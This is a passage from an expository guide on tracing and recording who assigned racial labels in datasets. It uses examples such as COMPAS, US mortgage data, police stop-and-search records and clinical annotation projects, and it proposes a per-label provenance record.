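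The case for preferring self-reported labels is strongest when people answered directly, found an acceptable option on the list and had little to gain or lose from their choice, as in a confidential patient survey. The case weakens when the answer brings money or a job, because two people who see themselves in the same way may then have different reasons to tick a box. Self-reports are still worth keeping in those cases, since most of the changes in declared race among Brazilian candidates in 2020 cancelled out. Researchers can note what depended on the declaration and check whether their findings hold with labels from a lower-stakes setting.

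In Brazil, commissions check the race declared by applicants for public jobs reserved under quotas. A former city council candidate in Porto Alegre told CNN that, to get a civil service post reserved for black and brown applicants, she had to bring childhood photographs and answer questions about her family's habits. Such checks may deter fraud, but they turn self-identification into a joint decision with officials who have their own idea of what a brown person's life is like. A dataset that recorded the result as "self-identified" would omit the officials' part in assigning the label.

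The same label would be wrong for Emília Pessoa's entries from before 2026 because, by her account, she did not choose them. An accurate record for those years would name her staff as the assigner and leave her own answer blank.

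## Tracing the origin of racial labels in an existing dataset

Journalists asked Emília Pessoa who had chosen the race on her election forms, and she told them. People who download a dataset can rarely ask the people it describes, so they have to rely on the documents that came with it, which often don't explain how the racial labels were assigned.

### How often the origin is missing

Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, read the documentation for 92 image databases that had appeared in recent research on facial analysis. Fifteen of them gave a race for every image, but only six of those included a description of how it was assigned. Two of the six recorded skin type or skin colour, which the study counted as race, instead of the usual racial categories, so at most four described how someone had assigned a race in the ordinary sense. Another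 25 databases gave summary figures for race or gender without labelling each image, and only one of those included a source for the figures.

Fairness researchers depend on racial labels more than most researchers do, but they did not disclose much more about them. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined 60 papers from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Twenty-four papers used specific racial categories, in 14 different schemes. Nine of the 24 gave a reason for their choice. Three disclosed how the researchers had handled multiracial people: one put them in a "mixed" group, one counted them as "other", and one dropped them. The paper with the "mixed" group reported results under three schemes. Asian and Hispanic people were listed separately in the first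 scheme but not in the second, and a reader cannot tell whether the second counted them as "Other" or excluded them.

Both counts cover work up to 2020, and one person coded all 60 papers in the second, so they are only a rough guide to current practice.

Sometimes the information exists but users miss it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 226 datasets from fairness research and described a "documentation debt" that includes both missing and overlooked records. One example is the sex variable in German Credit, a file of bank loans from the 1970s used in 35 of the surveyed articles. One code covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced, so nobody can reliably recover an applicant's sex from it. A 2019 report explained the error, yet researchers went on using sex as the protected attribute.

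A dataset's creators can also describe their labelling in detail and still give the labels a misleading name. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-5 could infer the age, gender and race of users of X, formerly Twitter. The labels they called "ground truth" came from a team of four annotators. Two annotators labelled each profile, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators judged race mainly from selfies, and partly from what users had written about themselves, and excluded anyone whose race seemed unclear.

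These labels mostly record observed race, and the exclusions remove the hard cases, as the filter did for the LAION-400M classifier. Yang and colleagues give the size of the labelled set as 120 profiles in one passage and 263 in another, so anyone who reuses it should first ask which profiles the team labelled.

### Working back to the labelling event

The file that a researcher downloads is often a copy of a copy. Tracing a label means finding the labelling event, then following the label forward through everything that happened to it afterwards:

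1. Find the first point of collection, where someone first chose a race for the person.
2. Get the form and read its list of options.
3. Get the instructions to staff, and check the entries for signs that staff followed them.
4. List every later merge and recode.
5. Look for a second source on the same people.

The first record sometimes contains more than the later ones. In Orange County, Florida, the jail's daily booking reports omit ethnicity, but the county still documents it if the arrest affidavit includes it, according to WFTV's *Law student to push Orange County leaders to add ethnicity*. A researcher with only the booking reports might conclude that nobody had recorded ethnicity. Writing to the people who made or managed the data is often worthwhile. Fabris and colleagues contacted dataset creators and other experts for their survey, and 79 sent feedback.

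The form matters because a missing option changes the meaning of the others. Police in Brookhaven, Georgia, recorded only race until the end of 2019, and they recorded about 61% of the people they arrested that year as "White". In 2020 they also recorded ethnicity, and 63% of the 986 White people they arrested in the first nine months were Hispanic, according to Rough Draft Atlanta's *Brookhaven police arrest statistics lacked Hispanic category for years* (2020). If the mix was similar a year earlier, most of the "White" people in the 2019 file were Hispanic too. Zilka, Butcher and Weller's *A Survey and Datasheet Repository of Publicly Available US Criminal Justice Datasets* reviews dozens of datasets, and their website, Criminal Justice Datasheets, makes this easier to check with a table column showing whether each one covers Hispanic people fully, partly or not at all.

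Instructions show how staff were supposed to record race, but staff may not have followed them. Florida officers are supposed to mark the race they perceive when they stop a driver, according to WLRN (2026), a public radio station. State troopers choose from six codes, according to the Miami Herald: W (White), B (Black), I (American Indian), H (Hispanic), A (Asian) and O (Other). WLRN reviewed the paperwork of one trooper who patrolled a mostly Hispanic city. He recorded 87 of the drivers he cited or arrested as White, 19 as Black, one as Other and none as Hispanic. Up to 25 of the 87 had a surname such as Hernandez, Martinez or Cruz.

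A driver called Hernandez may well have looked White to the trooper, but it is much harder to believe that none of the 107 drivers looked Hispanic to him. ProPublica found that sheriff's deputies in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, where 18% of residents were Hispanic, had marked only six people as Hispanic on more than 73,000 traffic tickets. A researcher who had only the form would see a Hispanic option and assume that officers used it. Comparing the totals with the local population would reveal the problem in a few minutes.

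The next step is to check whether the labels were recoded, which is easy when someone has left a note. The National Sleep Research Resource (NSRR) shares data from sleep studies, and its public page for one study's race variable lists three codes: White, Black and Other. According to a note on the page, staff condensed Asian, Hispanic, Other and "More than one race" into a single Other category to match the resource's other datasets. Anyone who wants to study Asian patients therefore needs to ask for the file from before the merge. Users also can't tell from the note who chose the original labels.

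Comparing category totals across versions of a dataset can reveal an undocumented recode. Suppose an old version lists 400 Asian people, 300 Hispanic people and 100 people under Other, and a new version lists 800 under Other. Somebody has almost certainly merged the groups. This check works only if an old version survives, so it is worth saving a copy of each release.

A recode can also hide disagreement. MORPH, a set of face photographs from public records, included 33 people whose pictures did not all have the same racial label, which is evidence that different labelling events had produced different answers. Scheuerman and colleagues quote the MORPH team's notes on how it cleaned up these labels. For some people, the team used the label that appeared on at least half of the pictures, a rule that can't settle the case of someone with two pictures and two different labels. For others, it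 looked at the pictures and chose a race if most of the team agreed. It put people who were hard to classify, including some of mixed race, under Other. An analyst needs the notes to find out how the team settled these cases, because the cleaned file shows only a single, consistent race for each of the 33 people.

For the last step, a second source may be another record of the same person in the same files. Abdu and colleagues describe a study by Lum and colleagues, who checked how consistently court data classified people by race and then chose the categories that caused the fewest conflicts. Surnames are a weaker substitute. Dasgupta and Milley, of the Miami Herald, used surnames whose bearers were at least 60% Hispanic in Census Bureau data to flag prison inmates whom Florida had recorded as White. Like the name-based estimates that auditors use, this method suits groups better than individuals,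 because up to 40% of the people with any one of these surnames are not Hispanic, and many Hispanic people have other surnames.

### The COMPAS recidivism data

Researchers have long used the race column in ProPublica's COMPAS data outside the original audit. Fabris and colleagues found the dataset in 81 articles on fairness, more than any other except Adult, which contains answers to a US government survey.

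The race labels in ProPublica's COMPAS data, including the 343 marked Other, came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from the office for 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records from the county clerk's website. A wrong match attaches one person's criminal history to another person's racial label, and ProPublica found errors in 15 of 400 randomly sampled cases (3.75%).

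That figure seems to describe a smaller group than the 11,757. The documentation for Responsibly, a software toolkit, breaks down the 6,172 defendants in ProPublica's main analysis by race and sex. Adding the sexes together gives these totals:

| Label | Defendants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,175 | 51.4% |
| Caucasian | 2,103 | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 509 | 8.2% |
| Other | 343 | 5.6% |
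| Asian | 31 | 0.5% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.2% |

Since all 343 were in the smaller group, the Sheriff's Office probably marked more people as Other among the 11,757.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* notes that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the COMPAS scores, so the racial label must have come from somewhere other than the questionnaire defendants filled in. A user might otherwise assume that defendants had reported their own race on it.

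Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, tried to trace where the racial labels in an existing dataset came from, using a list of documentation questions called CIRCSheets. She could answer the questions about the file itself, but almost none about who assigned the labels, when, or under what conditions.

| Question | Mickel's answer |
|---|---|
| Which categories does the file use? | The six in the table above |
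| Can a person have more than one label? | No |
| Does the scheme treat Hispanic as a race? | Yes |
| Where did the data come from? | Broward County, Florida |
| Why these categories? | No reason given, but they seem to follow the US census |
| Who decided each person's race? | Unclear |
| Did anyone ask about physical traits? | Unclear |
| What happened to multiracial people? | Unclear; perhaps Other, or one of their races |
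| When did Hispanic take priority over Black or White? | Unclear |
| What did the staff know about the groups they labelled? | Unknown |

Her suggestion about the census is doubtful. The federal standard at the time separated Hispanic ethnicity from race and had a category for Pacific Islanders, while the COMPAS file lists Hispanic as a race and has no Pacific Islander category. The file's six labels exactly match the six codes in the Florida state troopers' manual. That manual comes from another agency, and reporters described it years later, so it doesn't prove what the Sheriff's Office did in 2013. Still, a police code list is a more likely source than the census.

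Other documentation is just as unclear about who assigned the labels. The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, from Criminal Justice Datasheets, states in its entry on race that it is unclear whether the labels are self-descriptions, and in a later entry that "the data is not self-reported". Both could be true if the second statement refers to the file in general, but a reader who saw only that statement might take it as proof that officers had assigned the race labels.

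The best later evidence is *Race and Prosecution in Broward County, Florida* (Dunlea, Kutateladze and colleagues, 2022), which covers 30,699 cases that the Broward State Attorney's Office resolved in 2021. According to the report, law enforcement records a defendant's race, usually at the time of arrest, and Hispanic is one of the racial categories. Because a first look suggested that too few defendants had that label, the researchers also counted as Hispanic anyone with a surname for which at least 75% of bearers identify as Hispanic. This brought the Hispanic share to 13%.

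This makes a police officer or sheriff's deputy the most likely assigner in the COMPAS data too. The label most likely records observed race, although an officer could also have asked the defendant or copied an older record. The evidence is not conclusive because it describes a different office's database about eight years later. The two databases also seem to use categories differently. The 2021 figures have no Other or Native American group, and only about six cases (0.02%) involve Asian defendants. The Asian share in ProPublica's sample was about 25 times as high.

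An analyst could trace the labels further, starting with compas.db, the main database in ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*. According to a listing on Baselight, a data-sharing site, the raw COMPAS score file has its own ethnicity column, "ethnic_code_text", which the analyst could compare with the race column in the final file. The raw file has 60,843 rows. If each assessment takes up three rows, one for each type of score, the file covers about 20,300 assessments of 18,610 people. Some people were probably assessed twice, so the analyst could also check whether their labels changed between assessments. The most direct evidence would be the booking manual that the Sheriff's Office used in 2013, which may be available under Florida's strong open-records laws.

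The fairness toolkit AIF360 also changes the label ProPublica published. It reduces race to "Caucasian" and "Not Caucasian" when it loads the data, and its documentation shows the change. This would put 4,069 of the 6,172 defendants in the second group. Of these, 78% are African-American, and the rest are Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. Mickel found that a model's accuracy can depend on which groups go into such a broad category.

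The two-group version then became a separate dataset. *COMPAS Dataset*, a catalogue entry by Taskeesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2024), describes 6,167 samples with race as a binary attribute, white and non-white. A researcher starting from that description would have to trace the labels back through at least one recode and ProPublica's filtering just to reach the Sheriff's Office. Salvador would now be "non-white" if a deputy had recorded him as Hispanic, but he might be "white" if the deputy had followed the habits of the trooper in WLRN's report.

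### When the trail ends

If the analyst cannot establish who assigned a label, they should write "unknown" and list where they looked, because a blank field would not show whether anyone had tried to find out. A likely answer belongs in a separate note with the evidence for it, so that later users don't mistake a reasonable guess for a documented fact. For the COMPAS data, the assigner is unknown, but the note could say that it was probably a law enforcement officer, based on Broward prosecutors' data from 2021.

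Researchers should not assume that racial labels are self-identified, even in survey data. Fabris and colleagues describe the answers in Adult, the most popular fairness dataset, as self-reported. But Adult comes from the March 1994 Current Population Survey, in which one member of a household can answer for the others, so a spouse or parent probably supplied some of the labels. "Self-reported or reported by a household member" would be more accurate, and the distinction would matter in a study of how people of mixed descent describe themselves.

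An unknown assigner also limits what an analyst can claim. ProPublica's data support claims about defendants whom the Sheriff's Office recorded as Black, but not about defendants who identify as Black. An analyst can still check whether likely labelling errors could overturn a result. ProPublica found that COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk. For White defendants the figure was 23%, or 349 out of 1,488. Suppose that 300 of those 1,488 were Hispanic defendants mislabelled as White and, in the most extreme case, that COMPAS had rated none of them as higher risk. The rate for the remaining White defendants would be 349 out of 1,188, or 29%, still far below 45%.

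The gap between Black and White defendants therefore remains even with a fairly large error of this kind. Confusion between the Black and White labels could distort it more, but Baumgartner, a researcher quoted in ProPublica's report on Louisiana, says police generally record that distinction well.

Claims about Hispanic defendants are much less secure. If Broward officers recorded many Hispanic people as White, the 509 people labeled Hispanic in the sample may be mainly those who looked or sounded Hispanic to an officer, and COMPAS may have scored the others differently. The file does not identify the others, so an analyst cannot use it to calculate the difference. An analyst who needs to know how COMPAS treated Hispanic people in general should look for better labels instead of adding a caveat to these.

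## Recording who assigned each label, when and under what conditions

The main question about the COMPAS race labels is whether defendants stated their own race or a deputy judged it by eye. A Broward County deputy could have noted the answer at the booking desk in a few seconds, but nobody can reliably add it more than ten years later. People who create labels now can avoid this problem by keeping a provenance record with each label that states who assigned it, when, from what options, on what evidence and for what purpose.

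Benthall and Haynes ask for such a note on every racial label, but they describe the circumstances it should cover so broadly that a database designer has to split them into narrower questions.

### Ásta's account of conferred properties

The philosopher Ásta's *Categories We Live By* (2018) is a good source of questions to ask about each label. She argues that many social properties are conferred, meaning that people have them because of how others judge or treat them. In baseball, for example, a pitch becomes a strike when the umpire calls it one. The umpire is trying to track where the ball went and may get that wrong, but the call still determines how the game continues.

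Ásta asks of any conferred property what it is, who confers it, how, under what conditions, and what "base property" they are trying to track, knowingly or not. Suppose again that a deputy books Salvador, and this time enters Hispanic. After the arrest, the deputy confers the label by filling in a form using the jail's list of codes. The base property is harder to identify. One deputy may be trying to record where a person's family came from, while another records skin colour. Their labels could differ even if they saw the same people and used the same form. A provenance record should therefore include the question the assigner was answering, as well as the evidence they had.

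Philosophers dispute Ásta's view of race itself, but whichever view is right, the label in the jail's database is conferred, since it exists only because the deputy entered it. Ásta was not writing about data, so her list needs two more questions: did the person agree to the labelling, and what did later users do to the label?

### The fields

Each labelling event gets its own entry, starting with the label exactly as the assigner entered it. The entry should also give the assigner's type (the person, a relative, an official, an annotator or a program) and role, because "official" covers both funeral directors and deputies. Household surveys need an additional type, "the person or someone they live with". It also helps to give each official or annotator a code that stays the same across entries. Reporters could spot the Florida trooper who never recorded a Hispanic driver only because they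 could group the labels by officer.

The date should be the day the label was assigned. The dataset's release date is a poor substitute, since a file published in 2026 may contain labels from 2001. If only the year is known, the entry should be marked as year-only.

The version of the category scheme should be recorded along with its name. For example, the race code list published by HL7, a health data standards body, has a permanent identifier, an effective date, a version label and 921 codes, as reproduced in eHealth Suisse's *Value Set Race* (2014). A hospital can store the identifier and date instead of copying the list. But the codes don't show who assigned them, since 1002-5 means American Indian or Alaska Native whether the patient or a clerk chose it.

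The version of a set of ethnic categories matters because groups can move from one category to another. The UK government's *Stop and search* page classifies police searches by the ethnic categories of the 2001 census, which put Chinese people under "Other". The 2011 census moved them to "Asian", so anyone who compares these searches with 2011 population figures has to adjust for the move. In one year's figures, 538 of the 6,457 people under "Other including Chinese" were Chinese.

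The next condition to record is whether the assigner could give several answers. A tick beside White may mean "White is the closest" if the form allows only one answer, but it is more likely to mean "White and nothing else" if the form allows several.

A dataset should also record why a label is missing. Humberside Police's *Stop & Search* data for 2025 separate "not stated", for people who refused to give their ethnicity, from "not recorded", for cases in which the force has no record of an answer, possibly because the officer never asked.

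The evidence field lists what the assigner could see, hear or read, such as a face, a voice, a surname or an old file. The record also needs the purpose and stakes, because the Brazilian candidates' declarations are hard to interpret without knowing that campaign money depended on them. Annotators have stakes too, since those who earn a fixed sum per picture have a reason to hurry. The consent field should state whether the person knew about the labelling and which uses they agreed to, because permission to use a photograph doesn't include permission to guess the subject's race.

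Every later recode needs its own line, with the old value, the new value, the rule, the date and the person responsible. A user who finds only "non-White" in the file cannot tell which groups it covers, and the difference can affect a model's error rates. Mickel trained several models to predict reoffending on COMPAS data, each with a different set of groups that could be described as "White and non-White". The false positive rate for African-American defendants was 41.0% when the non-White group was entirely Black and 34.8% when it was entirely Hispanic.

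Corrections belong in the same place. The Home Office, which publishes police statistics for England and Wales, revised its figures after Dorset Police found an error in the self-defined ethnicity reported for people it had searched in the year to March 2023. A researcher who had downloaded the earlier file would need a dated correction to know why the two versions differ.

The last field states the basis for the record itself, which may be a note made at the time, a later reconstruction from documents, or unknown. Without this field, readers cannot tell a careful reconstruction from an eyewitness note.

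### Extra fields for programs

When a program assigns the label, the record should give the program's name, the exact model version, the prompt, the input, the raw scores and the threshold. Suppose a classifier gives Salvador's photograph a score of 0.55 for Black, 0.30 for Hispanic and 0.15 for White. It labels him Black if the threshold is 0.5 but returns "unclear" if the threshold is 0.6. If the team keeps the scores, it can apply a new threshold later without running the model again.

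The record should also point to the labels used to train the program, so that users can check for filters like the one applied to the LAION-400M classifier's training data.

It helps to record what the program found in a text separately from the category it chose. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for 51,840 texts in which language models invented characters. One step extracts any information about a character's race from the text, and another maps it to a category from a population source. If the text contains nothing that fits, the character gets a separate value meaning "not mappable". A team that later decides "Puerto Rican" belongs in a different category can redo the mapping without repeating the extraction.

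### One person with three labels

The table shows a complete record for Salvador. The events are invented, but each follows a practice described earlier.

| Field | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label as entered | Race: White. Ethnicity: Hispanic or Latino | Hispanic | Black |
| Assigner | Salvador | Sheriff's deputy, code D-417 | Paid annotator, code A-08 |
| Date | March 12, 2024 | August 9, 2025 | May 20, 2026 |
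| Question | "What is your race?" and "Are you Hispanic or Latino?" | None; a field headed "Race" | "Which group does this person appear to belong to?" |
| Category scheme | Federal standard of 1997 | Jail's list of six codes, version unknown | Black, White, Asian, South Asian; project guide 1.2 |
| Several answers allowed? | Yes for race, no for ethnicity | No | No |
| Evidence seen | His own knowledge | Face, accent, name on driving licence | One cropped photograph |
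| Purpose | Clinic's check on equal care | Identification | Test of a face detector |
| Stakes | None known | Label may follow him into court files | Annotator earns a fixed sum per picture |
| Consent | Yes, for care and quality checks | Not sought | Yes for the photograph, not for race labelling |
| Later recodes | None | February 2, 2026: research team changed Hispanic to "non-White" to match another file | None |
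| Basis for this record | Clinic's form and log | Booking log; jail could not find its manual | Project's annotation log |

An analyst who had only the three labels would see a man listed as White, Hispanic and Black in different files, and might suspect two clerical errors. The record of how each label was assigned resolves much of the conflict. Salvador had told the clinic that he was Hispanic, but its form also required a race. The deputy's form had room for only one answer. The annotator could not have chosen Hispanic, because it was not on the list. The remaining difference, between the race Salvador ticks and the race an observer saw in his picture, is real.

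The database should store these as three rows and never overwrite one with another. If the clinic adopts the 2024 federal standard and Salvador ticks only "Hispanic or Latino" on the new form, his answer becomes a fourth row. The March 2024 answer stays, because it was his answer to a different question. If the deputy pressed the wrong key, the correction is a new row that refers to the old one. Analysts who need a single race column can produce one from these rows by a stated rule, and different analysts can use different rules.

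The one exception should be when Salvador withdraws his consent, because the team may then have to delete an event entirely. It can still keep a count of deletions so that users know the file has shrunk.

Most of the twelve fields have the same answer for every label collected with the same form. A clinic that labels 100,000 patients can write down the question, scheme, number of answers allowed, evidence, purpose, stakes and consent wording once, and link each label to that description. The software can add the date and the staff login. Old labels take the most work, because someone has to find the form that was used.

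Privacy is a more serious objection. Suppose a file covers 10,000 patients, of whom 20 are American Indian, and its provenance records distinguish five hospitals, four types of assigner and six years. There are 120 possible combinations, so many of the 20 patients will be the only American Indian with theirs. A neighbour who knows where and when one of them registered could find that patient's row and read the diagnosis.

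A conflict between labels can itself be sensitive. Salvador's record shows that he calls himself White and that a stranger saw him as Black, and he may not want an employer or a cousin to know this. A sensible compromise is to publish a coarse version, perhaps with only the type of assigner and the year, and to limit the full record to approved users. The coarse version still needs a check for very small groups.

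### Documentation for whole datasets

Several widely used formats describe where data came from, but only for a dataset as a whole. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes that every dataset come with written answers to standard questions about its purpose, contents, collection, processing and uses. Mickel cites this and eight other frameworks for documenting datasets or models, including CrowdWorkSheets, Data Cards and the Dataset Nutrition Label, and argues that none addresses how people come to be in a racial category.

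Datasheets include a question about whether the dataset identifies any subpopulations and, if so, how. A conscientious team could answer it with a full account of who assigned race. But a team could also just write "by race and gender", because the question does not require details about assigners, dates or lists of options.

Mickel designed CIRCSheets to fill this gap. Five of its questions concern racialization.

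| CIRCSheets question | What an answer can leave out |
|---|---|
| Who determines a person's racial category, and is it the person? | Differences between rows, if patients labelled themselves in some and clerks labelled them in others |
| Does anyone ask the person about physical characteristics? | What an assigner saw without asking |
| Does anyone ask about cultural background? | What an assigner inferred from an accent or a surname |
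| How could the racial information be partial or incorrect, and with what effect? | A measured error rate, or any check against a second source |
| For an existing dataset with no such information, what are its source and cultural context, and has anyone studied its racial choices? | The merges and recodes between the source and the current file |

None of the five asks about the date of a label, the person's consent, or what they stood to gain or lose. Other parts of CIRCSheets cover the categories and the reasons for them, whether a person can have more than one, and the cultural backgrounds of annotators. The questions about cultural context are an advantage over a bare event record. For example, they would prompt an Australian team whose "Black" category means Aboriginal people to warn American users.

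A project uses a CIRCSheet to explain why it chose its categories and a provenance record to show what happened to each person. A good sheet might be enough for a small dataset that one team labelled in a single week from one set of instructions. It can't describe Salvador's three events, because the question "Who determines an individual's racial categorization?" has three answers in that case.

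Croissant, a metadata format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, has the advantage of being machine-readable. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files and columns in a standard form, and an extension for responsible AI adds entries for the collection period, the annotation protocol, the annotators' demographics and any automatic labelling tools. These entries also apply to the dataset as a whole. But because Croissant describes individual columns, a team could declare columns for the assigner, the date and the scheme, then record each labelling event in the data itself. This would meet Benthall and Haynes's demand without a new format.

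### US mortgage data

Some government forms have for years had a field for who assigned a race label. When someone applies for a mortgage in the United States, the lender must ask for their ethnicity and race, but the applicant may decline to answer. If the applicant declines in person, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's instructions, *Appendix B to Part 1003*, require the lender to record a race "on the basis of visual observation or surname" and to report having done so. An application made by video call counts as in person.

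The instructions also limit a lender who is judging by sight to the broad categories, while applicants can describe themselves as Puerto Rican, Korean or Samoan, or name a tribe. If Salvador declined to answer, a loan officer could record him as Hispanic and Black but not as Puerto Rican. The rule is sensible, since few loan officers could tell a Puerto Rican from a Dominican by looking.

CFPB's *Public HMDA* list of fields, named after the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, has up to five columns for an applicant's race and a separate one called "applicant_race_observed". In that column, 1 means that the lender used observation or surname, 2 means that it did not, and 3 means "not applicable". Observed labels from earlier years are harder to find. Under the rule then in force, lenders had to note race by observation when someone applying in person declined to answer, but they did not have to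 report that they had done so (CFPB, 2017).

Code 2 can appear in at least two cases where the applicant did not answer the question. According to the law firm WBK, the Bureau allows lenders to report code 2 when someone applies by post, phone or internet and leaves the question blank. An analyst can identify these cases because the race column will contain the code for "information not provided". A co-applicant may also answer for an absent partner, which an analyst can't detect because the public file has no code for it.

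Code 1 is also vague, since it covers a face seen in person, a face seen on a screen and a surname on a form. A flag with three values is far better than nothing, but it could mislead anyone who treats "not observed" as proof of self-identification. Separate codes for "applicant", "co-applicant on applicant's behalf" and "nobody" would solve most of the problem.

To protect privacy, the public version of the same data gives applicants' ages in bands and rounds property values to the midpoint of a $10,000 range, but leaves the observation flag intact.

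CFPB (2026) estimates that the whole collection takes 136 respondents about 1.5 million hours a year, or roughly 11,000 hours each. That total covers dozens of facts about each loan, and there is no separate estimate for the flag. Orrick's *CFPB receives rulemaking petition to remove Regulation C* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a nonprofit law firm asked the Bureau to abolish the collection, arguing that it exposes applicants to discrimination. In February the Bureau gave notice that it wanted to extend the collection.

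### Police records in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales can record two labels for the same person, the ethnicity the person reports (self-defined) and the ethnicity the officer perceives (officer-defined). The guidance in the College of Policing's *Transparent* requires officers to record every stop and search, and to note self-defined ethnicity even when they search only a vehicle.

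Separate columns for officers' and the public's labels let an analyst measure how often the two disagree, which a single race column cannot show. The analyst can also choose the label that suits the question.

Many people don't answer when asked to define their own ethnicity. The Metropolitan Police, which covers most of London, said that about 25% of its records had no self-defined ethnicity, so it releases officer-defined figures unless someone asks for self-defined ones. *Mark Pont to Jon Simmons*, a letter from the UK statistics regulator, reports that self-defined ethnicity was missing for 20% of searches other than vehicle-only ones, and that Home Office statisticians instead filled the gaps with the officer's label. The regulator welcomed this work but shared a user's concern about the quality of the officers' data.

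Filling gaps this way changes what the totals mean. Suppose police search 1,000 people, of whom 800 state their ethnicity and 100 of those say they are Black. Officers record 60 of the other 200 as Black. The Black share is 12.5% among people who answered and 16% in the combined column. The increase could mean that Black people are more likely to decline to answer, or that officers see some people as Black who would describe themselves as Mixed. An analyst can investigate which explanation is right only if the combined column keeps a flag for the source of each label.

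StopWatch, a group that campaigns on police searches, notes that the official figures now include all three measures: self-defined, officer-defined and combined. Readers therefore have to check which one they are using. Cambridgeshire Constabulary, for example, has published two tables on the same page, one by self-defined ethnicity and one of people on whom officers used force, by officer-defined ethnicity. The first lists 166 Black people and the second lists 660. The difference in who assigned the labels could explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it, because the tables also count different events.

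An ethnicity field on a form is useful only if officers fill it in. Figures from StopWatch show that ethnicity was stated in 54 of the Metropolitan Police's 98 searches (55%) under one counter-terrorism power in the year to March 2026, down from 93% in the year to March 2011. Publishing the completion rate each year would reveal this decline, which a description of the dataset as a whole would not show because the form still had the field.

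### Ontario and the medical journals

Ontario treats observed race as a distinct kind of data with its own rules. The province's 2018 anti-racism data standards call it "participant observer information", meaning a staff member's perception of the race of someone they are dealing with. The separate name makes it harder for later users to mistake a perception for an identity. According to the standards, this information can help reveal bias because staff act on what they perceive. Since 2020, Ontario police have had to record the perceived race of people on whom they use force.

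Medical journals record the source of racial labels in a sentence in the article instead of a field in the data. In 2021, the medical journal *JAMA* published guidance telling authors to state who classified participants by race and ethnicity, whether the classification came from the participants, an investigator, a database or another source, and why they collected this information. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also expects authors to say how they determined race. These rules take little effort to follow and reach thousands of studies. But people who download the data don't get the sentence with it, and an editor may accept "from the electronic health record", which doesn't mention the clerk who recorded the label.

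### C-REACT and FHIBE

Research datasets can record the evidence for a label in more detail than most official forms. In *C-REACT*, Bear Don't Walk, Pichon and colleagues (2024) took 17,281 sentences from the clinical notes of 12,000 patients in critical care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They studied what the notes revealed about race separately from how people would turn that information into labels.

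Four non-clinicians marked four types of clue in the text: country of origin, language, direct mentions of race and direct mentions of ethnicity. Ten clinicians separately assigned race and ethnicity labels to the sentences. If a note mentioned that a patient needed a Spanish interpreter, the non-clinicians would mark a language clue, and a clinician might or might not label the patient Latino. A researcher who thinks language is weak evidence can find and remove the labels based on it.

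The clinicians could also choose two labels outside the standard categories. "Not Covered" meant that the sentence indicated a race or ethnicity that no category fitted, and "No Information Indicated" meant that it gave too little information to choose one. Many datasets would have recorded both as Other or left both blank.

Keeping clues and labels separate exposed some questionable decisions. Clinicians had given racial labels to some sentences in which nobody had marked a clue. These sentences mentioned details such as food, jobs, immigration status or wars. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues do not regard such details as evidence of race, but they kept the labels so that users could decide for themselves.

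All ten clinicians labelled 5,834 of the sentences, including nearly all those with clues, and one clinician labelled each of the remaining 11,447. That makes 69,787 decisions, about four times as many as if one person had labelled each sentence. The repeated labels made it possible to measure disagreement where it mattered most. For every category with at least 300 sentences, each clinician's kappa against the majority of the others was above 0.6, and for half of the clinicians it was above 0.8. This shows that doctors interpret the notes in similar ways, but not that the patients would have agreed, since many notes simply state a race.

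The dataset also includes each clinician's original labels, which may put the annotators' privacy at risk. A code such as A-08 offers little protection in a team of ten, especially if the documentation gives everyone's ethnic background, as CIRCSheets suggests. An annotator who is identified might face criticism over a single hasty label. Projects can reduce the risk by reporting backgrounds for the team as a whole and warning annotators about it before they start. Police officers and other officials have a weaker claim to anonymity, because the public has an interest in how they use their powers. Only users who have completed training and signed an agreement can open the C-REACT files, which protects the patients and, to some extent, the clinicians.

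C-REACT's main weakness is that it documents the clinicians' labelling events very well but barely documents the original ones, when hospital staff wrote the sentences. The writer of each sentence may have asked the patient, looked at them or copied an earlier note. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the information came from patients.

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which *Nature* published in 2025, avoids that problem by working directly with the people in the pictures. Its 1,981 participants, from 81 countries and areas, consented to the use of their 10,318 images, can withdraw, and reported their own ancestry and pronouns. Sony recorded ancestry by region instead of race, so the benchmark can test whether a model works worse for people with African ancestry, but not whether it does for people whom strangers see as Black. Its treatment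 of consent is still a good example to follow, and a dataset that needs observed race could record it as a separate event with the participants' permission.

### Whether users act on documentation

All of this work assumes that people will read the records. The best direct evidence that they do comes from Karen Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). Boyd gave 23 participants a machine learning task with a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven also received a datasheet. They opened and used it, and they raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others.

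The result is encouraging, but the study was small, and people who know that a researcher is listening may read more carefully than they would at work. Boyd tested a description of a whole dataset, and nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with notes on individual racial labels. Mickel developed CIRCSheets through conversations with scholars of race and did not test whether it changes what engineers do. She warns that it would be less useful if people treated it as one more checklist.

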